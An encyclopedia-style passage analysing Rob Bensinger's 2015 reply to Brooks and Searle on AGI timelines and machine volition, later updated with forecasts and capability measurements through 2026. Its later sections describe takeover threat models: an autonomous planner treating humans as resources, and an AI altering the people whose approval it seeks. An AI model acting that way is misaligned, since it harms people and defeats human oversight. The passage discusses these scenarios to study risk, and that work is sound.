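# Rob Bensinger's 2015 reply to Rodney Brooks and John Searle on AI volition and timelines

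## The three texts and the dispute over narrow and general AI

*Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* is a blog post that Rob Bensinger wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that studies how to keep very capable AI safe. In the post, published on 8 January 2015, Bensinger replies to two critics of the fear that advanced AI could endanger humanity. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had told the public to relax, and the philosopher John Searle had reviewed Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and dismissed its central worry. Bensinger objects that both men argued against a position Bostrom does not hold.

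Much of the dispute depends on what "AI" means. Narrow AI is a system built for one task or a small family of tasks, such as playing chess or labelling images. Every working AI system in 2014 was narrow. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can do, across many fields. Writers draw the line between the two in different places, and Bensinger admits that nobody may yet understand AGI well enough to define it precisely. Superintelligence is Bostrom's term for an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all fields of interest.

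### The participants

Bostrom is a Swedish philosopher. When the Oxford Martin School interviewed him in September 2014 for *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*, he was a professor at Oxford and the founding director of its Future of Humanity Institute, which studied humanity's long-term future. His book became a best-seller. *The Doomsday Invention*, a *New Yorker* article (Khatchadourian, 2015), describes the book's central scenario as an "intelligence explosion", in which an AI gains the ability to improve itself and soon far exceeds the human mind.

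Brooks had run the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for a decade. He also co-founded iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and in 2008 he founded Rethink Robotics, which made the factory robot Baxter, according to MIT CSAIL's *Former CSAIL director's fear* (2014). He therefore knew the limits of robots at first hand. Searle held a chair of philosophy at Berkeley, according to his contributor's note in The New York Review of Books. He had argued since 1980 that running a program, however clever, does not amount to understanding anything.

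### Order of events

*Superintelligence* went on sale in Britain on 3 July 2014 and in the United States on 1 September, according to *Superintelligence* (2021), an encyclopedia-style web page about the book. Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking had already voiced fears about AI, which CNBC covered in a piece dated 21 June. Hawking also signed an article, "Transcending complacency on superintelligent machines", with the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI. Musk promoted Bostrom's book on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes".

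Searle's review, "What Your Computer Can't Know", ran in the *New York Review of Books* issue of 9 October 2014. It also covers *The 4th Revolution* by Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information at Oxford. The AI researcher Bill Hibbard (2014) disputed the review on 20 September in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, so some readers had seen it weeks before the issue date.

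Brooks posted "Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat" on his company's blog on 10 November, according to *Some AI items* (2014), a blogger's round-up from December. The website Robohub reprinted the post on 11 November.

On 14 November 2014 Edge.org, an online forum for scientists and writers, published *The Myth Of AI*, a talk by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier. Lanier (2014) objected to the mythology around the algorithms, not to the algorithms themselves. He compared this mythology to a religion and thought that talk of a superior new creature hides the people whose data make the programs work and who are not paid for it. Eighteen people contributed comments, among them Brooks, Russell and the psychologist Steven Pinker. MIRI responded on 18 November with a list of its own, *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014), and remarked that some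 participants had probably not had time to read Bostrom. In December Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, published *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), in which he welcomed the start of a serious debate. He guessed that the study of long-term AI risk might be where the study of ozone-damaging chemicals was in 1980, with a solution closer than pessimists feared, or where climate science was in 1975, with a few scientists assembling a first case and no consensus.

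Bensinger's post followed on 8 January 2015. On 19 February he added a note pointing to passages, which Searle does not mention, where Bostrom sets aside the question of machine consciousness.

This exchange is easy to confuse with a better-known event of the same month, the Future of Life Institute's conference in Puerto Rico from 2 to 5 January (Galef 2015, *AI Conference*). Tegmark and others had founded the institute in 2014. Its open letter on research priorities became public on 11 January, three days after Bensinger's post. Galef (2015), in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge (CSER), in *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), both give that date, although the institute's own page for the letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), now shows 28 October. The letter calls for research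 on making AI "robust and beneficial" as well as more capable. More than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers signed at the start, including Russell, Bostrom and Muehlhauser. Bensinger never mentions the letter, and he is answering the debate that ran through the press in 2014. Khatchadourian observed that each side of that debate tended to appear in caricature because it took place on blogs and in newspapers, outside peer-reviewed journals.

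### What each author wrote

Searle's review depends on a distinction he had used for years between things that exist whatever anyone thinks of them, such as mountains and molecules, and "observer-relative" things, such as money and marriage, which exist only because people treat them as money or marriage. He considers the computation in a machine observer-relative too. The electrical changes in a pocket calculator amount to adding 2 and 2 only because a conscious person can interpret them that way, whereas a human being who does the sum needs no interpreter. *Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence, almost, but not quite [biology]* (2017), a blog post with long extracts from the review, also includes the passage where Searle allows that engineers might one day build an artificial brain, perhaps from quite different materials. It would have to duplicate what a real brain does,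 as an artificial heart really pumps blood, whereas a computer model of a brain only simulates it. Searle concludes, from an argument about consciousness, that superintelligent computers rising up on their own are no real danger. Ned O'Gorman, discussing the review in The Hedgehog Review (2014), found several of its distinctions worthwhile but its reassurance weak, since people already behave as though computers believe and want things.

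In *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), Brooks writes as an engineer and says almost nothing about metaphysics. He grants that progress in AI is undeniable. Most of it came from deep learning, in which a many-layered network learns from large numbers of examples. Such a network can pick out pictures of cats, or predict from a rising temperature reading that a part in a jet engine is about to fail. But it does not know what a cat is, or that cats resemble dogs more than salamanders, and it has no goals. He thinks faster computers will not supply that knowledge or those goals. He puts malevolent AI centuries away and wants people to build useful machines.

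Bensinger begins by praising them both. Brooks, he says, does an excellent job of dispelling myths about current AI, and Searle exposes real ambiguities in how people talk about minds. But he finds that the two "scarcely intersect" with what Bostrom, Russell or Hawking had argued. People had turned the debate into a vote on their feelings about the word "AI". Anyone who associated it with films imagined mad scientists and robot armies; anyone who tested image-recognition software for a living imagined naive outsiders in a panic about robots. Against this he sets out three misconceptions, which he words as follows:

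- "Worrying about AGI means worrying about narrow AI"
- "Worrying about AGI means being confident it's near"
- "Worrying about AGI means worrying about 'malevolent' AI"

MIRI's November list already included versions of the points about nearness and malevolence. It had nothing similar to the point about narrow AI, which was the one Brooks's essay most directly prompted.

### Misconception one: narrow AI and general AI

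Brooks thinks people are alarmed because they mistake a striking advance in one part of AI for an advance towards "sentient volitional intelligence", meaning a machine with experiences and aims of its own. He describes two robots from his own companies to show how wide the gap is between such advances and such a machine.

Brooks calls the Roomba perhaps the most volitional robot in the world at the time, because it works without moment-to-moment direction from a person. It comes out on schedule and navigates around furniture that has moved since its last run. It slows down near obstacles, and three redundant methods of detecting a drop keep it from falling down stairs. It even has a rudimentary understanding of dirt: acoustic sensors in the suction system detect particles in the air flow, and the robot circles the spot until the noise falls below a set threshold. But unlike dogs and sheep,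 it does not recognise humans as a special category, and treats a person as another obstacle. It also does not understand that people have anything to do with the dirt, or that houses exist.

Baxter is less independent and more aware of people. A person trains it to do a task, which it then repeats. If it drops a part it is carrying to a box, it stops the motion because continuing would be pointless. Its software models the forces its arms should meet, so it can seat a part in a fixture, and it halts and backs off when it bumps into someone. But the software doesn't connect the person in its way with the person who trained it.

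Brooks says almost nobody was trying to give such a robot the knowledge of a system like Watson, the IBM program that answered quiz questions, because the difficulties were enormous and poorly understood and the benefits unclear. Part of the difficulty is what researchers call the symbol grounding problem, which is how to connect the words and symbols inside a machine to the things they stand for. He points to Cyc, a project on which Doug Lenat's team had spent some twenty years writing down common sense as millions of logical sentences. Other researchers found it useful, but it had not led to a system with even a simple understanding of the world.

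Bensinger agrees that these examples suggest the household robots of 2014 were not about to conspire, but he replies that nobody in Bostrom's camp thought they were. No one, he writes, is asking about "a conspiracy of roombas and chatterbots". He compares the objection to answering a report on the human cost of climate change by saying that it is snowing outside. His evidence comes mostly from Bostrom's job as director of the Future of Humanity Institute, which studied technologies on a scale of centuries, alongside natural catastrophes and the settlement of space. A director with that focus would be unlikely to lose interest in a critical technology on learning that it was 50 years off.

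This evidence is indirect, because it concerns what Bostrom would probably care about, and the post doesn't discuss his actual argument until later. MIRI's November comment is firmer support. In it, MIRI says safety work should start early because the problem is difficult and might take decades of preparation, and expressly denies that the reason is a belief that AGI is "likely in the next decade or two". Readers of LessWrong, a forum with close ties to MIRI, expressed similar views in *Rodney Brooks talks about Evil AI and mentions MIRI [LINK]*. One called it nonsensical to worry that existing projects were dangerous, and another expected AGI in the far future but would not endorse the call to relax. Although these are only a handful of commenters, Brooks's diagnosis doesn't fit them, and they are the sort of people it ought to fit.

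The snow comparison is too strong, however. Climate scientists can set a measured long-term trend against one cold day. In 2014 nobody had a comparable measurement of progress towards AGI, and the abilities and limits of narrow systems were among the few kinds of evidence available. Bensinger partly concedes this in a footnote, saying that building an AGI will probably require narrow methods to become more powerful and more general. If so, the Roomba's inability to recognise people is relevant to how far off AGI was, but it doesn't settle whether a general system would be safe once somebody built one.

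Bensinger says that both critics matched Bostrom to a stereotype. The charge is fair against Searle, who was reviewing Bostrom's book, but against Brooks it assumes a target he never named. In his first sentence, Brooks says he is responding to a run of articles in the mainstream press and to prominent people "in tech but not AI" who were speculating about malevolent machines. That description fits Musk but not Russell, and Brooks names neither of them, nor Hawking, nor Bostrom. A writer at Motherboard presented the essay as an answer to Musk and Hawking. Brooks and Bensinger also judged the press differently. Brooks thought the alarm in it came from basic misunderstandings of AI, while Bensinger was surprised at how thoughtful most of the coverage was, though he suspected that most readers took away only that Hawking found AI scary.

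Brooks applies his verdict to MIRI as well as the newspapers. He names it as an organisation with researchers "worrying about evil AI", and he calls worry about intentionally evil AI "pure fear mongering" and a huge waste of time. MIRI's staff had good reason to answer that, because their worries about AI did not depend on it being evil. Bensinger's distinction therefore corrects Brooks's account of MIRI but does not challenge most of what Brooks says about robots.

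Brooks, Searle and Bostrom do not appear to have published replies to the post. Floridi, whose book Searle had reviewed along with Bostrom's, called the review "astonishingly shallow and misguided" in a letter to The New York Review of Books. Searle replied by defending his reading of Floridi's book, but did not discuss Bostrom's again. Brooks kept to his view. In a video that The Robot Report covered, he described AI systems as "very narrow tools", and in a later essay he said that human-level AI is of course possible in principle, though far off.

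Brooks (2015) makes the point best in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, his answer to Edge.org's annual question for 2015, where he does not mention Bensinger, MIRI or Bostrom. He explains there why narrow successes mislead people. When a person labels a photograph "a baby with a stuffed toy", an onlooker rightly assumes that this person can also say where in the picture the baby is, and would know how to pick it up or where to hold the bottle. A program that produced the same label in 2014 could do none of that, and a collage of baby parts might fool it. Similarly, chess programs beat every human player but cannot explain a move to a pupil. Brooks diagnoses the mistake better here than in his November essay, because he explains how it happens. But his diagnosis still applies only to people who infer general ability from a narrow performance,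 and Bostrom's case does not need that inference. Brooks admits that "we really have no idea how hard it will be" to do the research that might close the gap between performance and competence.

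## Timelines: whether uncertainty justifies confidence that AGI is far off

Timelines are estimates of when AGI will arrive, best given as probabilities over a range of dates. Brooks admitted that nobody knew how hard the remaining research would be, yet he predicted that malevolent AI was centuries away. Bensinger questions that inference when he discusses the second misconception on his list, that worrying about AGI means being confident it is near. He thinks that not knowing when AGI will arrive is no reason to believe it is far off, and that a person can take the danger seriously without expecting AGI soon.

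### Brooks's case for centuries

In his Robohub essay, Brooks argues from the history of flight. Winged aircraft had existed for over a century, he writes, before engineers such as Russ Tedrake at MIT could land one on a branch, as birds constantly do. Faster computers gave these engineers better tools, but the advance came from understanding the mathematics of stall, which is when a wing loses lift. Brooks likewise expects that Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, will not by itself produce a machine that understands the world.

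Brooks also argues that deep learning, besides not giving a machine goals, does not help it explain how it knows something, what follows from that knowledge, when the knowledge applies, or what would be different if it were false. A malevolent AI would need all these abilities. It would also need a direct understanding of the world, hands or other tools that could handle objects better than people can, and enough insight into people to outwit them. Brooks considers each of these much harder than landing on a branch. He expects the work to occupy thousands of scientists and engineers for, "most likely, centuries". With spectacular luck, he thinks, AI might have the intentionality of a lizard within 30 years, by 2044. He also doubts that simulating a human brain offers a short cut, and first wants to see a simulated worm that produces all of a real worm's behaviour.

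The flight comparison isn't enough to support Brooks's conclusion. Aircraft carried passengers, mail and bombs for decades before any could perch. A machine could likewise become very useful or very dangerous while failing at things an animal does easily.

### The record of AI forecasts

Brooks cites Armstrong and Sotala (2012), *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, to show that when AGI will arrive is an open question. He describes both men as MIRI researchers, but only Kaj Sotala worked there. Stuart Armstrong worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford. They used a database of 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint where a forecaster had given a range. The two then compared the 62 predictions they had marked as expert with the other 33.

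Twenty-one of the expert predictions (34%) and 13 of the non-expert predictions (39%) put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years ahead. Experts often differed from one another by fifty years, and 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala found little support for the theory that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from death, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the forecaster's expected lifespan.

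Armstrong and Sotala had reasons to expect AGI forecasts to be poor. People acquire good judgement where they soon learn whether they were right, and no AGI forecaster had had that feedback. Steady work is fairly predictable, but new insight is not. They gave the example of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and argued that no mathematician could sensibly have predicted when it would be solved. They concluded that everyone should become much less certain about AI timelines. Brooks reports a "strong bias" towards dates 15 to 25 years away, whereas Armstrong and Sotala call their figure for the experts weak evidence.

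Part of the study later turned out to be wrong. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced the comparison of experts with non-experts to a misread spreadsheet column. The column recorded how somebody had arrived at a prediction, for instance by appeal to expert authority or by a causal model, and did not record whether that person was an expert. Several people therefore appeared on both sides of the comparison, including Brooks himself. Sotala (2016), in a post also titled *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction and said that Grace could find the mistake only because the data were public. Armstrong then sorted the predictions by who had made them:

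| Group | AI 10 to 25 years away | AI more than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

These percentages come from small samples, but they contradict Brooks's statement that experts and non-experts predict alike, and they suggest that people who choose to work on AGI are the most optimistic about it. They do not show that any group is accurate. The database also appears to count a 1970s survey by the AI researcher Donald Michie as one prediction, though Michie polled about ten times as many people as had made public forecasts by 1980. Most of his respondents expected no human-level AI by 2014. The failed optimistic predictions that Brooks cites therefore come mainly from people who volunteered a date.

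### From "nobody knows" to "not for centuries"

Sotala himself objected to Brooks's use of the study. In a blog comment that Bensinger quotes, he found it curious that Brooks says everyone is guessing and then, in the next paragraph, declares human-level AI too far off to worry about. Sotala concluded that it might come soon or take a long time, and that nobody should be too confident either way.

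Suppose, for illustration, that a person is unsure even of the order of magnitude of the time until AGI, and spreads belief evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10 to 1,000 years. Their median estimate is 100 years, and they give about a 26% chance that AGI takes more than 300 years (log(1,000/300) ÷ log(1,000/10)). But they also give about a 24% chance that it arrives within 30 years (log(30/10) ÷ log(1,000/10)), which is within a working lifetime.

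Ignorance alone does not determine these probabilities, however, because they also depend on the choice of scale. If the same person spreads belief evenly over calendar years instead, the chance of AGI within 30 years falls to 2% and the chance of a wait beyond 300 years rises to 71%. Sotala is right that "nobody knows" cannot justify "not for centuries", but Brooks could still justify it with evidence about the size of the task.

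Brooks's best defence is that he has such evidence. He uses the forecasting record to discredit other people's dates but bases his own on the list of missing abilities. A person can see that a machine lacks several essential parts without trusting anyone's forecast, including the average expert's. Brooks adds a timescale to this reasoning in his August 2026 essay *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, where he writes that a new research idea needs ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, and sometimes much longer. Neural networks took about sixty years to become today's language models.

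This is a good argument against expecting AGI in 2020, but it does not show that AGI is centuries away. Three new ideas developed one after another, at ten to twenty years each, would take thirty to sixty years. For a timeline of centuries, Brooks needs the harder cases to be typical, but in 2015 he conceded that nobody knew how long the research would take or whether deep learning would reach a dead end. He also assumes that each ability on his list needs its own invention.

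### Bensinger's reply

Bensinger suspects Brooks assumed that anyone who calls AGI safety urgent must think AGI is imminent, and that anyone who thinks so must have got the idea from Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil is an inventor and futurist who extrapolates exponential growth in technology. He expected that around 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test by conversing well enough to seem human, and that intelligence would expand vastly in the mid-2040s. Searle made a similar assumption about Bostrom, writing that *Superintelligence* warns of an "impending apocalypse" and of intelligent computers that will come soon.

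Bostrom's dates were later than those of the experts. In a 2013 survey of the most cited researchers in AI, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person by 2024, a 50% chance by 2050 and a 90% chance by 2070, assuming science continued without serious disruption. Bostrom thought a 10% chance that such machines would still not exist in 2075, or even 2100, was too low. He did expect superintelligence to follow soon after the first AGI, but Bensinger explains in his post for MIRI that this is a separate question from when AGI will arrive. Someone can believe that quantum computers will quickly upend computer security once they work without believing that they will work soon.

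Bensinger also uses an analogy to flight before the Wright brothers. An educated person in 1850 knew of a long series of failures and could reasonably doubt that anyone would fly a heavier-than-air machine within 60 years, but had no good grounds to say that such flight was centuries away. Bensinger warns against hindsight, since he chose an invention that succeeded, and he accepts that AGI researchers might be as far from success as would-be aviators were in 1750. The analogy therefore shows only that not knowing how to build something is different from knowing that it will take centuries, and it gives no probability for AGI.

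Bensinger argues for working on safety early, even if AGI may be remote, because safe AGI may be much harder to build than AGI. Learning that AGI is 200 years away would be little comfort if safe AGI were 250 years away. He cites the computer scientist Kathleen Fisher, who explains that security usually lags behind capability because researchers have little interest in securing something before they know it is possible, and because companies regard security as a cost.

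The figures of 200 and 250 years are hypothetical, and the conclusion depends on them. If safety research needed only 50 years and AGI were known to be 200 years off, the research could wait 150 years. Early work might also be wasted on designs that nobody builds. As evidence that such work can be useful, Bensinger points to cryptographers, who prepared for quantum computers before the machines existed. His case is strongest when he combines the time safety research takes with uncertainty about when AGI will arrive, because then waiting risks starting too late.

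### Brooks's forecasts since 2018

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published a list of dated predictions, many in the form "no earlier than", and promised to review it every year until 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) found that he had been a little too optimistic overall. In July 2026 he settled several forecasts ahead of time in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026).

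| Forecast made in 2018 | Date given | Brooks's view in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | Correct: language models in 2023 |
| A conversational agent with long-term context and no obvious repeated patterns | Laboratory version no earlier than 2023, in use by 2025 | Too optimistic, because lasting memory is missing |
| A robot that helps elderly people with several physical tasks | No earlier than 2028 | Correct, and really much further away |
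| A robot that carries a parcel from a vehicle to inside the front door | In use no earlier than 2028 | Correct, with no plausible demonstration yet |
| A robot that can get around almost any US home | Laboratory version no earlier than 2026, product no earlier than 2030 | No laboratory demonstration |
| Dexterous robot hands in general use | 2030 to 2040 | Open, with very slow progress |
| An AI with an ongoing existence at the level of a mouse | No earlier than 2030 | Open |
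| A robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | No earlier than 2048 | Open |
| A robot that understands people as a six-year-old does | Not before 2050 | Open |

Brooks's record in robotics is impressive, particularly compared with the promises of robot companies. But a "no earlier than" forecast fails only if the technology arrives early, so it counts as correct even if the real wait is ten times longer. These dates also don't test the claim that AGI is centuries away, because "not before 2050" is compatible with arrival in 2051.

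Brooks answers "No and yes" when asked whether he saw language models coming. He had predicted that something big would arrive in 2023 at the earliest, and that researchers had already published its key idea. They had done so in 2017, but he did not foresee that it would be language models. He grades this forecast generously, because he had predicted something beyond deep learning, and language models are very large deep-learning networks.

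Current models also have much of what Brooks found missing in 2014. They can explain why a cat is more like a dog than a salamander, draw out the implications of a fact, and answer questions about what would follow if it were false. They can also give reasons for their answers, though these may not describe what produced the answers. Brooks still considers tracing an output to the data behind it unfinished work, and expects the models that can do it to be the most useful. Models pursue goals that people set for them, and whether those goals count as the models' own is part of the dispute over volition.

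Brooks's three requirements have been met unevenly. Robots' hands remain far inferior to human ones, and Brooks expects this to hold beyond 2036. But he had written "hands and/or other tools", and a model that writes and runs software has other tools. Models still lack much of the physical understanding he asked for, but their knowledge of people, at least as people appear in text, goes well beyond anything he described in 2014. His caution was justified for household robots but far too great for intellectual work done on a computer.

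### Measured progress and expert opinion in 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs to do tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. The tasks are largely in software. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons now double about every 3.6 months. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

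The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, while the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The pace of progress has surprised insiders as well. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, had guessed in January that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, after a new model's horizon was estimated at roughly 12 hours, she thought her forecasts were much too conservative.

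Progress is less clear where success is hard to check. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A 27-hour horizon does not mean that a model can replace a person for 27 hours of any kind of work.

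Expert opinion has moved less than the measurements. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel of experts and skilled forecasters. It defined AGI as a system that outperforms the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times the cost of a person. The median date was 2050, according to Lee's *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (2026, in Korean). That matches the 2013 survey, although the 2026 definition requires more skill and excludes physical work. The panel also answered before the advances of the second half of 2026.

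Others expect AGI much sooner. Lee contrasts the panel with the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report*, which predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) covers experts who think superintelligence may arrive as soon as 2027. Sotala's 2014 advice still looks right, given how much informed people disagree.

Brooks himself now sounds more uncertain. In *Does until it doesn’t and doesn’t until it does*, an essay of 8 November, Brooks (2026) grants that neural networks and reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding success, have had "tremendous success after success". He compares them to steam power, which transformed the world for two centuries but was the wrong technology for aeroplanes. He says current methods may also reach their limits, but writes "We do not know" about when that will happen and how far they can go.

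### Computing power and MIRI's own timelines

Bensinger called Brooks's point that more computing power alone does not produce intelligence "entirely correct". Read literally, it was, but both men underestimated how much computing power would contribute. In 2019 Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in "The Bitter Lesson" that general methods that exploit growing computing power had repeatedly beaten systems built around researchers' own knowledge. Brooks replied within days in "A Better Lesson" that people had just moved their ingenuity elsewhere, for example into designing the networks, and that Sutton ignored the cost of the computation and data.

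Later events have partly supported both Sutton and Brooks. Developers made language models far more capable by training similar networks with much more computation and data, as Sutton would have expected, but new methods also mattered. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* places a speed-up in 2024, when companies released models trained to reason at length before answering. It cautions that the speed-up may be narrower than the headline figures suggest, since mathematics and programming are easy to check. A LessWrong post from early 2026, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, attributes the faster pace to a rapid increase in computing power for reinforcement learning and predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. The slowdown had not appeared by November, since time horizons that double every 3.6 months still grow about tenfold a year. In robotics, events have so far favored Brooks, who suggested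 in January that the "bitter lesson" there might be for people who think more data will solve everything.

Bensinger's other statement, that MIRI's director was relatively sceptical of early AGI, was consistent with what MIRI had said in November 2014, but it also soon became outdated. By 2017 MIRI's researchers gave AGI before 2035 a moderately higher probability, on average, than they had a year or two earlier. In 2021 Nate Soares, who had succeeded Muehlhauser as director, put the chance of AGI by 2070 at about 85%. That is no bolder than the estimates in the 2013 survey, but Soares added that he would not be very surprised to learn that some group was already close to building AGI. One of his reasons, which bears directly on Brooks, was that people had called AGI distant fifteen years earlier because machines could not do things like recognise images, play Go or help programmers, and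 machines had since learned to do nearly everything those people had cited.

Bensinger meant his argument to hold for any date, so MIRI's change of mind does not refute it, although it makes the argument harder to get across. In 2015 he could point to people who worried about AGI but expected it late. By 2026 many of the most prominent warnings gave a date in the same decade, and critics understandably disputed those dates.

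Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change* that the case for a significant risk of catastrophe rests on the expectation that companies will soon achieve AGI. Because nobody knows how to build AGI, they argue, any rational estimate of the risk should be "minuscule". They have a fair point against some opponents, because a forecast that AI research will be fully automated by 2028 needs an account of the bottlenecks, and they find none in the paper they criticise. A catastrophe caused by AGI by 2030 is also improbable if AGI is unlikely to exist by then.

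But they again assume that the risk depends on AGI being imminent, and like Brooks they move from not knowing when AGI will arrive to being confident that it is far off. They first call the claim that AGI is near "highly uncertain", which is reasonable, but a few paragraphs later they treat the risk as almost nil. Their remark that anyone who knew how to build AGI would already have done so was equally true of powered flight in 1902. A low probability of AGI this decade limits the danger only for this decade. To show that the total risk is minuscule, they would also have to show that AGI is unlikely in later decades or that it would be safe when it came.

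## Volition: whether a dangerous machine needs a mind or malice

Searle thought AGI would not be dangerous, whenever it arrived, because a computer has no motives and so cannot set out to harm anyone. Bensinger answers both Searle and Brooks under the third misconception on his list, that worrying about AGI means worrying about "malevolent" AI.

### Searle's argument

Volition means having aims of one's own and acting on them. Searle believes that this takes a conscious mind, and his argument against Bostrom runs roughly as follows:

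1. The danger people fear is that superintelligent machines will destroy humanity from motives of their own.
2. Real motives require consciousness.
3. A computer manipulates symbols whose meaning depends on an observer, and this does not produce consciousness.
4. Therefore the danger is not real.

Searle supports the third step with a thought experiment called the Chinese Room. Writing in Scientific American in 1990, he imagined himself in a room with baskets of Chinese symbols he cannot read and a rule book, which corresponds to a computer program. People outside pass in symbols, and he uses the rule book to choose which symbols to pass back. If the rule book is good enough, his answers look like a native speaker's, although he understands no Chinese. He concludes that a computer running the same program does not understand Chinese either, because it has nothing that he lacks. The Stanford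 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* quotes a broader version from 2010, in which Searle says that running a program is not sufficient by itself for consciousness or intentionality.

Searle also argued that nothing is a symbol unless somebody treats it as one, so he considered a pocket calculator's arithmetic observer-relative. Preston, who reconstructs this argument, quotes Searle as calling it "the really deep problem". It goes further than the Chinese Room argument, in which Searle accepted that a computer manipulates symbols and denied only that it understands them.

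Neither argument rules out a conscious machine. Searle allowed that engineers might build an artificial brain with the causal powers of a real one, and by his own reasoning such a machine could have real malice.

### Two meanings of "intentionality"

Searle uses "intentionality" to mean a mental state's being about something, as a fear of dogs is about dogs. Intentions have it, but so do beliefs and fears. Brooks uses the word more loosely, to mean how far a machine directs itself. In his Robohub essay, he says the Roomba may have the most volition and intention of any robot, and he calls Baxter "a little less intentional". Yet in the video that The Robot Report covered, he said that no AI system had any intentionality. Searle would say that the Roomba has none and that better software alone could never give it any.

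Brooks, unlike Searle, bases his argument on the difficulty of the engineering. He thinks a malevolent machine would need intent and a deep understanding of people, and he expects both to take centuries to develop. He never says that a computer could not have them, and writes only "Maybe, but perhaps not" on whether brains and computation are the same thing. A machine that plainly formed its own plans much sooner than he expects would therefore prove Brooks wrong, but Searle could still deny that it had a mind.

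### Bensinger's reply

Bensinger mostly disputes the first step of Searle's argument rather than his theory of mind, because the danger Bostrom describes does not depend on the kind of motives Searle has in mind. His post for MIRI contrasts two stories. In the Hollywood version, AI becomes more human-like as it becomes more intelligent, until it acquires pride or resentment and rebels. In the version he attributes to Bostrom, AI gets better at building and testing predictive models and at planning, which means generating sequences of actions and choosing those that rank highest in a preference ordering. Companies have economic reasons to make such systems more powerful and more general, and to use them to design better AI. The systems become more autonomous and harder for people to inspect. Such a system would then probably come to treat people as resources or competition simply by carrying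 out its highest-ranked plans.

No step of this scenario mentions consciousness. Bostrom had also addressed the point in his book, which is "noncommittal regarding qualia", the felt qualities of experience. In a footnote, he disagrees with Searle by name and adds that whether a machine could have "true intentionality" seems irrelevant to his concerns. Searle did not tell his readers that Bostrom had set the question aside, though a reviewer may think Bostrom was wrong to do so.

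Bensinger's best example comes from Searle, who denied that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, literally played chess, because it was not conscious of playing. Bensinger asks the reader to imagine being trapped on a giant chessboard where Deep Blue steers a robotic knight that can crush people. That person would want to know which outcomes Deep Blue tends to produce and how good it is at producing them, and whether it meets a definition of "chess player" would not matter. Bostrom's AGI would be like Deep Blue, but it would work on arrangements of physical objects instead of chess positions. Anyone who dislikes the words "goal" and "belief" can describe it without them.

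His real-world case is Knight Capital, a trading firm. In 2012 defective code in its algorithms produced millions of automated trading decisions and lost the firm $440 million in 45 minutes. The algorithms had no ill will, and they were good at doing something their programmers had not intended. This shows that software can do great harm without malice, which few people would dispute. Bostrom's argument also depends on a general planner being possible and staying competent while it pursues the wrong thing. Knight Capital is only weak evidence of that, because its algorithms did one job.

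Bensinger's comparison with invasive species is closer to the case of AI. An invader can drive its competitors to extinction without hating them or having evolved to attack them. It only needs good strategies for seizing limited resources. But natural selection shaped the invader to survive and reproduce, whereas people choose what to train an AI to do. Bensinger accepts that an AGI need not make decisions the way an animal does, and he uses the comparison mainly to stop readers from picturing a human villain.

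Hibbard had made much the same objection in September 2014. He wrote that Searle "has this backwards" because the danger of AI lies in its behaviour. In his examples, which do not require malice, a computer might delude itself about what it observes or alter the people whose approval it is meant to earn. He also expected people to use superintelligent machines against one another and to neglect the dangers while they competed.

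### Russell's optimisation example

Russell explains how a machine could cause harm by doing exactly what its designers specified. In his MIRI post, Bensinger quotes Russell's reply to Brooks and others, where Russell says his main concern is the ability to make high-quality decisions, not "spooky emergent consciousness". A high-quality decision here is one that scores well on the objective the designer wrote down. If the objective mentions only some of the variables the machine controls, the best solution often pushes the others to extreme values.

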